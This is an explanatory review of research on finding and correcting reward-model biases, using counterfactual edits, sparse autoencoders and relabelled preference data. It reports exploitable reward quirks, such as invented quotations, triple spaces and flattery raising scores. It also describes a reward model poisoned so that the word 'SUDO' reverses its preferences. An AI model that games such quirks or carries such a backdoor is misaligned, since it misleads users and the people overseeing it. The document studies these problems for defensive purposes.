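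There are far too many longer answers to score each one, so Christian and colleagues used an algorithm that starts from filler text and repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. In one model, "LOVE" scored 4.6 alone and 9.0 inside double asterisks, which chatbots use to mark bold text. When allowed more tokens, the algorithm produced gibberish such as "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" Its high score shows that the reward model is unreliable on unfamiliar text, but it is weak evidence about what annotators got wrong, because they are unlikely to have compared responses like that.

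### One test from start to finish

Fluent responses raise a different problem because their properties occur together. In the earlier example about South Africa's president, the preferred answer was correct, longer and more cautious, so any of these properties could have caused its high score. A counterfactual pair separates these possible causes by using two responses to the same prompt that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one property.

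*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* uses such pairs to test Skywork-V2-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time. One suspected bias was that the model gives extra reward to responses that quote an official or organisation without citing a source. In one pair, a user asks whether an update to the video game Elden Ring secretly let PlayStation and PC players play together. The original response says that it cannot verify this. A second language model makes the smallest edit that adds the suspected property, inserting an invented quotation from the game's developer, "No crossplay changes."

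The reward model scores both versions. The researchers repeat this over many prompts and average the differences to get the strength of the bias:

R = average of [r(response with the property) − r(response without it)]

For the uncited quotation, R was between 1.10 and 1.29, depending on which language model made the edits. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 1.2 predicts that annotators would choose the version with the invented quotation 77% of the time.

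A positive R alone does not show a bias, because people might also want the property. The last step is to measure J, the share of pairs in which a judge chooses the version with the property, counting a tie as half. The researchers call the property a bias if R is above zero and J is below 50%. Here, J was between 8% and 18%.

The judge was a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, because asking people about every pair would have cost too much. The researchers then reviewed the final candidates and kept only those that people would find undesirable. This procedure is enough for an invented quotation, which hardly anyone would defend, but it is less convincing for matters of taste or for errors that the judge and the annotators share.

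The edits can also change more than the feature being tested. When the researchers tested the effect of long, dense bullet points in lists of ideas for TikTok videos, one editing model's edits raised the reward by 6.37 on average, while the other two models' edits raised it by 0.27 and 0.99. The first model had probably changed something else. The researchers therefore used three editing models and required a significant effect with at least two of them.

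### Automating the suspicion

Someone still has to think of the property to test. Many audits start from biases that researchers already know about. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured five high-quality reward models and found that biases concerning length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist despite earlier work on them. They also found new biases towards the styles of particular language models and towards the order of the answers. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* hands the task of proposing biases to a language model, in the following steps:

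1. The researchers write 20 topics, such as Python debugging or requests for a political opinion. Language models turn these into varied prompts, and six open models answer them.
2. The reward model scores the answers. A language model reads several answers to the same prompt and lists properties that might account for the scores. The researchers reverse the scores first, so that it looks for what the apparently bad answers have in common. They also do not mention reward models, in case it simply repeats biases described in its own training data.
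3. A language model merges similar proposals, which leaves 64.
4. The researchers test each proposal with counterfactual pairs and keep the 16 that best combine a high R with a low J.
5. A language model writes four variations of each survivor, and the testing starts again. After five rounds, ten candidates remain for each topic.
6. The researchers test these on new prompts with all three editing models and a stricter statistical threshold.

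Seventeen candidates from seven of the 20 topics reached a final test on prompts the search had not used, and ten passed on both R and J. The table shows four that passed and two that did not.

| Property added to the response | Topic | Change in reward | Judge chose the version with it | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Political opinions | +1.00 to +1.27 | 2% | Yes |
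| Uncited quotation from an official | Made-up events | +1.10 to +1.29 | 8% to 18% | Yes |
| Claim to learn continuously | The model's own consciousness | +0.57 to +0.95 | 11% to 12% | Yes |
| Advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | +2.46 to +3.20 | 17% to 26% | Yes |
| Ending with "Hope this helps!" | Python debugging | +0.88 to +0.96 | 50% | No |
| Long bullet points | TikTok ideas | +0.27 to +6.37 | 18% to 33% | No |

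The uncited quotation was one case of a broader pattern. The researchers wrote and tested their own description, which covered any specific but false detail about an event that never happened. Such details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, which corresponds to a predicted 93% preference for the fabricated version, but the judge chose that version only 16% of the time. The researchers speculate that rewards like this may be one reason RLHF makes language models more convincing.

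A typing error in one sampled response led the search to triple spaces, a property few people would think to test. The error prompted the proposal "minor spelling or typographical errors", which lowered the reward, as did its first variation, repeated words. The next variation, extra spaces between words, raised the reward by 0.91, and the search reached triple spaces one round later. None of the original responses on this topic had triple spaces, so a language model trained against these scores might never produce them and get the higher reward. If annotators rarely saw such spacing either, the bias probably reflects a gap in the training data more than a mistake in the labels.

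### How well does the search work?

The researchers checked the counterfactual test against seven formatting biases, several of which earlier work had reported. On a broad mix of prompts, only bold text raised the reward, by 0.39. On requests for how-to guides, lists also raised it, by 2.30. These results agree fairly well with earlier findings on another reward model. But the researchers supplied these properties by hand, so the check supports the test but not the search that normally supplies the properties to be tested.

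One experiment tested whether refinement helps by comparing three searches, each limited to 320 candidates. The first used five rounds with four variations of each survivor, the second used three rounds with eight, and the third, a best-of-n search, tested all the candidates once and kept the best. Each search was scored by adding up the strengths of the biases it found, counting near-duplicates for less. Five rounds did best and best-of-n worst. The order was roughly the same across the six topics that produced any results, but each version was run only once. The first two proposals in the series that led to the triple spaces both lowered the reward and would have failed on their own, which suggests why refinement might help.

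They also planted biases to see whether the first round of proposals would include them. They gave a fixed bonus to responses with a certain property, such as section headings or an opening like "Sure", and then added random noise to the scores. The language model often proposed the right property even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. This suggests that the language model was partly listing whatever stood out in the responses, whether or not the scores supported it, so the counterfactual test is needed to separate real biases from plausible guesses.

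### Testing an explanation in both directions

He, Wu and colleagues (2026) turn that test into training data in *RewardExplainer*. Their explainer is a language model that reads a prompt with two scored responses and describes a property that might explain why one scored higher. To check each description, they add the property to the lower-scored response, which should raise its score, and remove it from the higher-scored one, which should lower its score. A description can pass the first check just because the edit improved the response in some other way, but it is less likely to pass both checks by accident. They then train the explainer to favour descriptions that passed both checks over those that did not.

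On three reward models, the best version of the explainer passed both checks 41% to 48% of the time. GPT-4o, which had no such training, passed 35% to 38% of the time. Before He and colleagues added the feedback from the edits, the explainer had only learned to imitate GPT-4o's explanations, and it did about as well as GPT-4o or worse. Even after that feedback, more than half of its explanations failed at least one check, so a fluent explanation of a reward model's scores may be unreliable.

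He and colleagues then applied the explainer to 50 pairs of responses scored by the model RM-Mistral-7B and grouped the results into six suspected biases. They illustrate each bias by editing an answer to a question about a system whose expected accuracy is about 70%. One edit changes "You can expect" to "You should expect", which sounds more decisive. Another adds that the answerer is 80–90% confident, a figure with no basis in the question. The others pad the answer, polish its wording, repeat the user's details or bring in related topics. These features are subtler than length or bold text, and an annotator in a hurry could easily mistake any of them for quality.

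He and colleagues also used the suspected biases to repair the training data. They took pairs of responses in which people had preferred one, kept that one unchanged and added one of the biases to the rejected response. A reward model trained on these pairs has to learn that the superficial property does not make a response better. RM-Mistral-7B's score on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to superficial tricks, rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Most of that gain came from having more data of any kind, since the same amount of ordinary preference data raised the score to 76.2%. The targeted pairs made a clearer difference on JudgeBiasBench, a second test of bias, where they raised the score from 69.0% to 74.5% and ordinary data raised it to 70.1%. The model's general ability to judge answers fell by about a percentage point.

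### What such searches miss

This kind of search can test only proposed biases, and the proposals depend on which responses are in the sample. In the experiment with planted biases, the language model was most likely to name a property when many responses had it and many did not. It tended to miss properties that were rare or that nearly every response shared. Later rounds can reach some rare properties, such as the triple spaces, but the search found those only because a single typing error led it toward them.

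The search in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* also could not detect biases that appear only in long responses, such as ten-page reports, because it limited responses to 1,024 tokens and discarded unfinished ones. It told the editing models to keep each response about the same length and avoided properties that would require major changes. These restrictions help isolate the effect of each property, but they exclude length, the best-known bias, and errors that run through a whole argument.

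A search can also miss patterns that it has no way to represent. *UNMASK* (2026) looks for surface patterns that predict which response people chose in RewardBench 2. Many of the patterns it found were structural, such as passing a certain length or having a certain number of list items, and a search through words and phrases cannot represent these. In the part of the benchmark about following precise instructions, none of *UNMASK*'s 95 candidate patterns held up. There may have been no surface pattern to find, or the method may have been unable to represent it.

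Averaging over varied prompts can also hide a bias. Across all 20 topics, the effect of triple spaces on reward ranged from +2.37 for conspiracy theories to −3.68 for workplace emails. The average was only +0.07, so an audit that pooled the topics would have found almost no effect.

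## How can learned features show what annotators rewarded?

The searches in the previous section could test only biases that a person or a language model had proposed. Researchers can instead train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find the main ways responses differ, then check which of those differences correlate with an annotator's choice or a high reward.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

When a language model reads text, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, often a few thousand long, called an activation. One concept can be spread over many of these numbers, and one number can contribute to several concepts, so reading the numbers one at a time is often unhelpful.

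An SAE rewrites the activation in terms of features. An encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from z. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, a study of how reward models judge safety, used this version:

z = TopK(W_enc (x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here W_enc and W_dec are tables of numbers that training adjusts, and b is an offset. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the squared distance between x and its reconstruction x̂. Li and colleagues used 16,384 features and let 64 be active at once. Other versions replace TopK with a penalty on the total size of z, which also pushes most entries to zero.

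Each column of W_dec is a fixed pattern for one feature, so the reconstruction is a weighted sum of patterns. For example, the SAE might rebuild one token's activation as 2.1 times pattern 17, plus 0.8 times pattern 4,092, plus 62 smaller terms. Because the SAE can use only a few patterns for each input, it does best with patterns that recur across many inputs. People can often recognise what these patterns stand for, but the training objective does not require the patterns to be recognisable.

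The features come without names. To name one, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active and look for what they have in common, often by asking a language model. The resulting name can be misleading. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows a feature that was active on the double asterisks around bold text, in advertisements for houses and elsewhere. GPT-4o-mini had described it as "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts". People do put such things in bold, but anyone relying on that description would look for a bias towards content, when the feature tracks punctuation.

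### Reading a preference dataset through 32 features

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) applied an SAE directly to preference data, without needing a reward model. Their method, WIMHF, distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators expressed. For example, if both responses to every prompt give equally secular advice, the choices cannot show whether annotators favour secular or traditional advice, however many labels the developers collect.

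WIMHF first finds how the two responses in each pair differ, without using the annotators' choices. An embedding model turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that summarises its meaning. WIMHF subtracts one response's list from the other's and trains an SAE on the differences. This SAE has only 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. Movva and colleagues found that adding more features produced near-duplicates and hardly improved predictions of annotators' choices. They also let features take negative values, so a positive value means the first response has more of some property and a negative value means the second does.

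The second step is to describe the features. For each one, GPT-5 reads five pairs with high values and writes a short description of what separates the two responses, such as "uses emojis". It repeats this with different pairs until it has five descriptions. A smaller language model then reads 300 new pairs and records which response, if either, fits each description better. A description's fidelity is the correlation between these verdicts and the feature's values. WIMHF keeps the description with the highest fidelity, but drops the feature if that correlation is not statistically significant. On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), it kept 22 of the 32 features.

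With 300 pairs, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, so the check removes plainly wrong descriptions but not vague ones. Movva and colleagues treat the descriptions as a starting point and advise reading pairs with a range of feature values.

The third step relates each feature to the annotators' choices through a logistic regression:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature's value for the pair, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α, β and γ are numbers fitted to the data. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with α + βz + γℓ in place of the reward gap. β measures how the odds change with the feature among pairs with the same difference in length. Without the length term, β would also reflect annotators' preference for length whenever the feature is common in long responses.

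Movva and colleagues report each effect as a change in win rate, which is the predicted chance that response A wins when A has more of the property, minus the chance that A wins when response B has more. They shuffled the order of the responses, so the two chances should add up to about 100%. An effect of +19 points therefore means that the response with more of the property wins about 60% of the time.

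They analysed seven datasets: LMArena, HH-RLHF, PRISM, Community Alignment, a collection of Reddit comments ranked by votes, PKU-SafeRLHF (which concerns safety), and the mixture of preference data for the model Tulu 3. The table shows some of the effects they found.

| Dataset | Property of the response | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
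| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Will not give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

Some preferences reverse between datasets. For example, flippant jokes raise a response's predicted win rate in Reddit and LMArena data but lower it in HH-RLHF. Developers often combine several such datasets to train one reward model, and the conflicting preferences may then cancel out or have unintended effects.

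Before the analysis, Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems. Correctness may decide most of the annotators' choices on these questions, and embeddings are unlikely to encode it. The filter makes the remaining results easier to interpret, but it leaves WIMHF untested on one of the most worrying kinds of error, in which annotators prefer a confident wrong answer to a right one.

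### How much of the annotators' choices do the features explain?

Movva and colleagues compared predictions from the 32 features with those of an ordinary reward model trained from a 3-billion-parameter language model. They measured both by AUC, which is the chance that a predictor favours A more strongly in a randomly chosen pair where the annotator chose A than in one where the annotator chose B. Random guessing scores 0.5.

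On average, the features recovered 67% of the reward model's gain over guessing, but the share varied widely among the five datasets for which Movva and colleagues give separate figures.

| Dataset | AUC of reward model | AUC of features | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.716 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.687 | 70% |
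| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.587 | 30% |

On LMArena, a few readable properties predict votes almost as well as a reward model does, but on HH-RLHF the features miss most of what the reward model learned. The embeddings had already lost some of this before the SAE was applied, since a linear predictor using all 1,536 embedding dimensions reached only 0.647. A developer could therefore get a clear list of preferences for HH-RLHF and still miss much of what a reward model would learn from it.

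Annotators' own explanations offer another check on the features. Some Community Alignment annotators wrote down why they chose a response, and WIMHF never used these explanations. A language model checked whether each of 5,000 explanations matched at least one feature active for the same pair of responses. It found a match for 60.4% of them, compared with 33.3% when it used the same number of randomly chosen inactive features.

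This agreement shows only that WIMHF found a relevant property, not that it got the direction of the preference right. The language model was instructed to ignore direction, so an annotator who liked a discussion of AI would count as matching the feature "does not discuss AI". A mismatch does not prove that the feature was irrelevant either, because people often misreport their own reasons.

Movva and colleagues also compared WIMHF with *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), which derives readable principles from preference data. It uses a language model to suggest reasons for the choice in each individual pair, then groups and ranks the suggestions. They took each method's top ten properties for each of five datasets. Of WIMHF's 50 properties, 43 had a statistically significant link to annotators' choices, compared with 28 of the 50 from *Inverse Constitutional AI*.

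The principles from *Inverse Constitutional AI* tended to be general, such as answering directly with specifics, and they missed the preferences on LMArena for unsafe responses and for formatting. But in a regression on PKU-SafeRLHF that included both methods' properties, eight of the ten from *Inverse Constitutional AI* remained significant, while only four of WIMHF's did. Each method can find preferences that the other misses.

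### Relabelling the votes against refusals

The strongest preference on LMArena was against refusals. The effect was −31 points, which means that a refusing response wins only about 35% of the time against an equally long one that refuses less. Where the feature was strongest, the refused requests were toxic, and annotators overwhelmingly chose the other response, which often contained unsafe content. A separate feature showed a 14-point penalty for avoiding sexual content. That penalty did not change when Movva and colleagues removed every pair containing an explicit refusal, so dislike of refusals does not fully explain it.

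These votes may reflect what LMArena's users wanted. They count as errors only if the developers want a model that refuses such requests, and the developers have to decide that on grounds other than the data. Once they have decided, they can use the feature to find the labels to change.

Movva and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. They then trained a reward model on the altered data and tested it on the safety section of RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. Without the swaps, the reward model scored 8.9%, so it had learned to favour unsafe responses. With 1,000 swaps, it scored 46.2%. Its accuracy on everything else, including mathematics and following instructions, changed by no more than the margin of error.

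The LMArena releases used in the study contained about 240,000 comparisons before filtering, so a small share of the labels caused much of the problem. However, the repaired model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. The method also depends on choosing a sensible number of pairs. The refusal feature is active in 16% of LMArena's pairs, and some weaker cases may involve needless refusals that annotators were right to reject.

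LMArena also calculates its public chatbot rankings from the same votes. After the swaps, the ratings of 16 of 30 models changed by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose by 112.

Not every strong preference calls for this treatment. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered a response's win rate by 48 points, a larger drop than refusing caused on LMArena. But Movva and colleagues estimated the effect for each annotator separately and found that about 18% preferred paragraphs. Relabelling those annotators' choices would replace a real preference with the majority's. Movva and colleagues instead gave each annotator an individual weight for this feature. With 16 conversations per annotator to learn from, this improved the prediction of their other choices by about 1%.

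WIMHF falls between inspecting trained models and repairing data. It fits a model to the flawed judgements, but the model is small enough to read and is fitted before the main training run, so developers can still correct the labels. WIMHF looks for patterns across pairs, so it does not need several annotators to judge each pair. If everyone who voted on LMArena disliked refusals, checking for disagreement between annotators would not reveal that preference, but the regression would.

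### Why predicting a choice is not the same as causing it

Movva and colleagues say they cannot be sure their features affect annotators' choices. The regression controls for length but not for other differences between the responses.

The sustainability result is easy to misread. The annotators probably penalized these answers by 34 points because they had drifted off the subject, not because they promoted environmentalism. One user who asked for elegant outfits for a formal event was told to rent or buy second-hand. Another who wanted to build a first website was advised to pick a host that runs on renewable energy. A dislike of environmentalism also seems less likely because 75% of the annotators described their politics as centrist or left-leaning.

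The distinction matters less for predicting what a reward model will learn, because the model can use any property that predicts the labels. A model trained on these pairs might penalise answers that mention sustainability even when the user asks about it. The distinction matters more when developers choose a remedy. If annotators disliked irrelevance, the labels are right and the dataset needs examples in which sustainability is relevant. Swapping the labels would reward the irrelevant answers.

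The relabelling experiment shows that the labels on the refusal pairs had helped to make the reward model unsafe, because changing them changed the model. It does not show that annotators disliked refusal itself, since a refusal can also be curt or preachy.

Correlations with reward have the same weakness. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) describes an SAE trained on text sorted by reward. Its features mostly reflected whether a solution was complete, and the researchers did not claim that they caused good reasoning. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) makes the general point that changing a feature more strongly associated with a behaviour need not have a larger effect. To measure the effect, researchers have to change the feature inside the model and observe the output.

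### Switching features off inside a reward model

WIMHF uses embeddings from a separate model, so it shows what a reward model could learn from the data. An SAE trained on a reward model's own activations shows what that model represents. It also allows a direct test called ablation, in which researchers set a feature to zero, rebuild the activation from the remaining features and run the rest of the reward model. If the score changes, the model was using the feature.

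In 2024, researchers trained SAEs on six layers of a reward model that had about 7 billion parameters and was trained on HH-RLHF. Each SAE had about 32,000 features. The researchers studied the 2,000 pairs in which the scores of the chosen and rejected responses differed most. Ablating every feature separately would have taken too long, so they used a quick approximation to pick the 300 features most likely to affect the score, then ablated those one at a time.

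Many of the important features were superficial. One was active on the phrase "I don't know", and removing it raised the score of one response from 4.79 to 6.02. Others lowered the score for repeated text and web addresses, so much that an answer with a made-up web address scored lower than an irrelevant fact about Paris. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised its score, as did telling users that they were right and the model was wrong.

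The ablations confirmed that these features affected the score, but the features usually explained only part of the effect. Removing three features linked to admitting a mistake lowered the inflated score without bringing it back to normal. Removing the five strongest features for web addresses did not eliminate the penalty. The model may spread one bias over many features, or the edited responses may have differed in other ways.

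The researchers doubted that their method, as it stood, could find spurious features across a large dataset without guidance. Some candidates, such as features active on film titles and famous names, did not lead to working examples. The researchers found it much easier to start with a suspicion and look for matching features. A reader asked whether guessing at a bias and testing it with counterfactual pairs would work just as well. The researchers had not made that comparison, and simpler tools have since outperformed SAEs on some other tasks.

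They did suggest that SAEs have one advantage over editing alone, because an SAE can show which other features an edit changed. For example, someone who shortens a response to test for a length bias might also remove its final full stop, which affected this reward model's scores. Checking for such changes might have explained why one language model's edits to the TikTok lists in the previous section raised the reward so much.

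Sun and colleagues suspected that reward models favour text with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold. They generated 500 pairs of responses with the same wording, one formatted and one plain, and looked for features that were consistently more active on the formatted version. They then set the ten best candidates to zero in six reward models and measured the effect on RM-Bench, a test that varies correctness and formatting separately.

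| Type of comparison in RM-Bench | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answer plain, wrong answer formatted | +7.3 |
| Both answers formatted alike | −1.0 |
| Correct answer formatted, wrong answer plain | −5.1 |

We would expect this pattern if the reward models had been using formatting as a shortcut. Accuracy rose where the shortcut had hurt it and fell where the shortcut had helped. The small change in the middle row suggests that the intervention did little other damage. Such damage was a risk because rebuilding an activation through an SAE is never exact and shifts the scores somewhat even when no feature is removed.

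The ten features account for only part of the bias. Before the intervention, the six models were on average about 42 points more accurate when formatting favoured the correct answer than when it favoured the wrong one. Afterwards, the difference was still about 30 points.

Sun and colleagues also tried a simpler intervention without an SAE. They averaged the difference in activations between formatted and plain responses and subtracted it from every activation. The models' overall accuracy fell from about 70% to between 48% and 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The average difference evidently contained information the models needed to judge content. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes a more selective method that also needs no SAE. It finds the individual neurons whose activity most closely tracks a bias chosen in advance, then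 cancels their influence on the score.

Features found in one reward model can have a different effect in another. When Sun and colleagues took the ten features from one model and removed them from the Tulu 3 reward model, accuracy rose from 34% to 62% where formatting favoured the wrong answer and fell from 92% to 54% where it favoured the correct one. The removal overcorrected, leaving the model slightly more accurate when the correct answer was the plain one.

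### Testing features by changing the labels

Li and colleagues located safety features in reward models but tested them through the training data, much as Movva and colleagues did with refusals. They first trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 comparisons concerning safety. An SAE then gave them the activity of each feature at the ends of sentences. They scored each feature by how much more active it was in chosen responses than in rejected ones:

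s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

Here h⁺ and h⁻ are the feature's total activity in chosen and rejected responses, and C is a constant that keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated how closely the top features related to safety, and Li and colleagues kept the 32 that got the highest rating. On a random sample of 100 features, GPT-4o gave the same rating as people more than 80% of the time.

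The top-ranked feature is another example of why names need checking. GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, but its score was +0.59, so it was more active in the responses that annotators preferred. This may be because safe responses often name the harm they refuse to help with. If so, the feature tracks harmful topics, and the description is wrong to say that the content engages in or promotes harm.

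Li and colleagues used the 32 features to rank every comparison by how strongly its label favoured the safer response. They then flipped the labels at the top of the ranking, which should make a reward model less safe if the features had picked out the labels that matter for safety. The table compares how three ways of choosing which 5% of all labels to flip affected the larger model.

| How the flipped labels were chosen | Safety accuracy | Chat accuracy |
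|---|---|---|
| No labels flipped | 94.9% | 89.1% |
| At random | 93.9% | 84.6% |
| By the reward model's own scores | 81.1% | 54.5% |
| By safety features | 75.1% | 90.5% |

Flipping labels chosen using the features reduced safety performance the most and did not harm chat performance, so those labels specifically taught safety. Flipping 0.5% of labels, about 500, reduced safety accuracy to 86.9%.

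In the reverse experiment, which is closer to data cleaning, Li and colleagues removed the comparisons at the bottom of the ranking, where the label seemed to favour the less safe response. Removing 4% of the comparisons raised the larger model's safety accuracy from 94.9% to 96.5%, while removing the same number at random lowered it to 94.3%. The gain is small, partly because the model had little room to improve, but the feature-based method beat random removal in both models at all five removal sizes they tried.

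These experiments confirm that the chosen labels affected the reward model. They do not show that the model uses the 32 features to calculate its scores, because Li and colleagues left the test of switching those features off to future work.

### Preferences that flip when the meaning stays the same

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) starts by inducing mistakes in a reward model. The researchers took pairs of responses that the model had ranked correctly and changed the text in ways that should not affect which response is better. In one example, the model had correctly preferred the answer that the Declaration of Independence was signed on August 2, 1776, to the answer July 4. After the researchers added a warning that the first answer might be harmful or misleading and a note that the second was helpful and safe, the model preferred the second.

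They also had GPT-4o rephrase the most influential words until the preference flipped. A third test used a reward model whose preferences reversed whenever the word "SUDO" appeared in the prompt, because other researchers had deliberately put false labels on 10% of its training data.

A classifier given the SAE features of one Skywork reward model distinguished rephrased pairs from unaltered ones 95% of the time on data from HH-RLHF. The same kind of classifier did no better than chance on the raw activations. The features therefore differ between altered and unaltered text, but a feature could respond to the new wording without affecting the reward model's score.

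To test that, the researchers suppressed the features whose activity had risen most after the alterations. On HH-RLHF, this restored the correct preference for 26% to 44% of rephrased pairs, depending on the reward model, and for 25% to 61% of pairs with added phrases. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered pairs that the models had originally ranked correctly, from 100% to between 75% and 92%. One model's score on RewardBench 2 dropped from 83% to about 60%.

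The result was much clearer in the corrupted model, where suppressing the features most affected by "SUDO" restored 95% of the reversed preferences and left 96% of the unaltered pairs correct. The same intervention on raw activations restored less than 1%. Only in this test, of the three, did a known, systematic error in the labels cause the mistake. It shows that an SAE can locate such an error precisely enough to undo it, at least when a single word triggers it and the researchers already know the word.

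The researchers also trained a small correction that uses all the SAE's features to adjust the final score. On HH-RLHF, it restored 81% to 100% of the preferences that the added phrases had flipped and usually did less harm to unaltered pairs. But for three of the four models, it restored only a fifth to a third of the rephrased pairs. Because the correction learned from examples of the right answer, its successes show that the features contain enough information to repair the score, but are weaker evidence about which features caused the original mistake.

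## When a reward model is biased, did the bias come from the annotators?

Researchers knew why the word "SUDO" reversed one reward model's preferences, because other researchers had planted false labels in its training data. Developers usually find only the bias and have to work out its cause. The cause affects the remedy, since correcting labels may do little about a bias the model had before it was trained on them.

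### Four possible sources

The bias can come from the annotators, for example if they tend to choose the longer of two equally good answers. It can also come from chance correlations in the responses they compared. Suppose one of two chatbots is more accurate and also happens to write more lists. Annotators who care only about accuracy will mostly choose answers with lists, so the reward model may learn to reward lists even though every label is right.

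A third possible source is the pretrained model that the reward model is built from, which has already learned associations from huge amounts of text. The last is the choice of training procedure, including the reward signals, their relative weights and any AI judges that replace annotators. The training procedure can create a bias or enlarge an existing one.

| Possible source | Test | Result that points to it |
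|---|---|---|
| Annotators' judgements | Show people pairs that differ only in the property | People choose the version with the property |
| Chance correlations in the responses | Compare those choices with the training labels | Chosen responses in the training data have the property more often, but people do not favour it in controlled pairs |
| Pretrained model | Train different language models on the same labels | The bias depends on the starting model |
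| Training procedure | Change the procedure but keep the labels and starting model | The bias changes |

### What people choose when only one property changes

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) gave people and models the same pairs of answers, each designed to differ in one property. They studied length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. A language model rewrote an answer to add the property, then rewrote the result to remove it. They compared these two rewrites so that any quirks of the rewriting model would appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and their majority vote counted as the human preference.

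The four reward models were all trained on Skywork, a collection of preference datasets. Averaged over the five properties, the correlation between having more of the property and being preferred was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. The models conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations, only modestly better than guessing, which would conflict about half the time. However, pairs that differ in one property can be nearly tied, and the majority of three people is then a noisy measure of preference. A second group of people would probably also conflict with the majority in some evaluations.

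The averages also combine properties that seem to have different causes. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, when only one response was structured as a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. People favoured lists even more clearly in the controlled pairs, and the reward models' choices differed from theirs on only about 15% of those pairs. The bias towards lists therefore looks like a real human preference.

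Jargon shows the opposite pattern. When only one response in a training comparison used jargon, it was the chosen one 54.4% of the time, but people liked jargon less in the controlled pairs. The reward models disagreed with them on more than half of those pairs. We would expect this if jargon tended to accompany answers that annotators chose for other reasons. The evidence is indirect, though, because the people who judged the controlled pairs had not labelled the training data. Most of them also had to justify each choice in writing, which may have made technical words less likely to impress them.

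Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected response had one of the properties, much as He and colleagues later did with *RewardExplainer*. Conflict with the human majority fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The original models had favoured lists about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers slightly less often, so penalising these properties moved the models further from people's choices. That may be an improvement for sycophancy, because the majority's choice is an unreliable measure of the ground truth when people like being flattered.

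### Biases inherited from the language model

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian and colleagues kept the labels fixed and changed the starting model. They measured two groups of values that psychologists distinguish. Agency concerns individual goals ("freedom", "success"), and communion concerns relationships ("love", "family"). Among ten leading reward models, those built on Llama tended to rank agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, while the Gemma models favoured communion.

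Those reward models also differed in other ways, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from small versions of Llama and Gemma and used the same settings and the same set of about 77,000 Skywork comparisons for both. After every 1,000 training steps, they scored every token in the vocabulary as an answer to the question about the greatest thing ever. The gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four measurements, then settled about a third of the way through training and never closed.

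Annotators cannot have caused this gap, because both reward models learned from the same labels. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that the original language models gave to these words, even in versions not yet trained to follow instructions.

More preference data weakened the inherited bias. Christian and colleagues trained reward models on between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another collection, and needed roughly 100,000 to mitigate the difference between models built on Llama and Gemma. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons. Christian and colleagues also examined a pair of reward models that other researchers had trained with a method designed to preserve the language model's ability to write. This pair still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. The training method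 may therefore affect how much inherited bias survives, but Christian and colleagues did not test its effect separately.

This test can detect a bias only if the starting models differ in it. If Llama and Gemma had both learned from web text to associate flattery with good answers, reward models built on them would share that bias and the comparison would show no gap.

### Comparing a reward model before and after

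In *SEAL*, Revel and colleagues studied what the HH-RLHF dataset had added to a reward model by comparing two public models from the OpenAssistant project. The earlier model was trained on three datasets about tasks such as summarising, and the later one was trained on those three plus the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF.

GPT-4 Turbo marked each response for 19 features. Two were target features, helpfulness and harmlessness, which the dataset was supposed to teach. The other 17 were what Revel and colleagues call spoiler features, such as eloquence and a positive tone, which a reward model might learn by accident. They then fitted a regression to each model's rewards:

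r(response) = α(prompt) + sum of β(feature) × t(feature) + error

Here t is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 otherwise, and α is a separate baseline for each prompt. β is the feature imprint, the number of points the feature adds to the reward when the other features stay the same.

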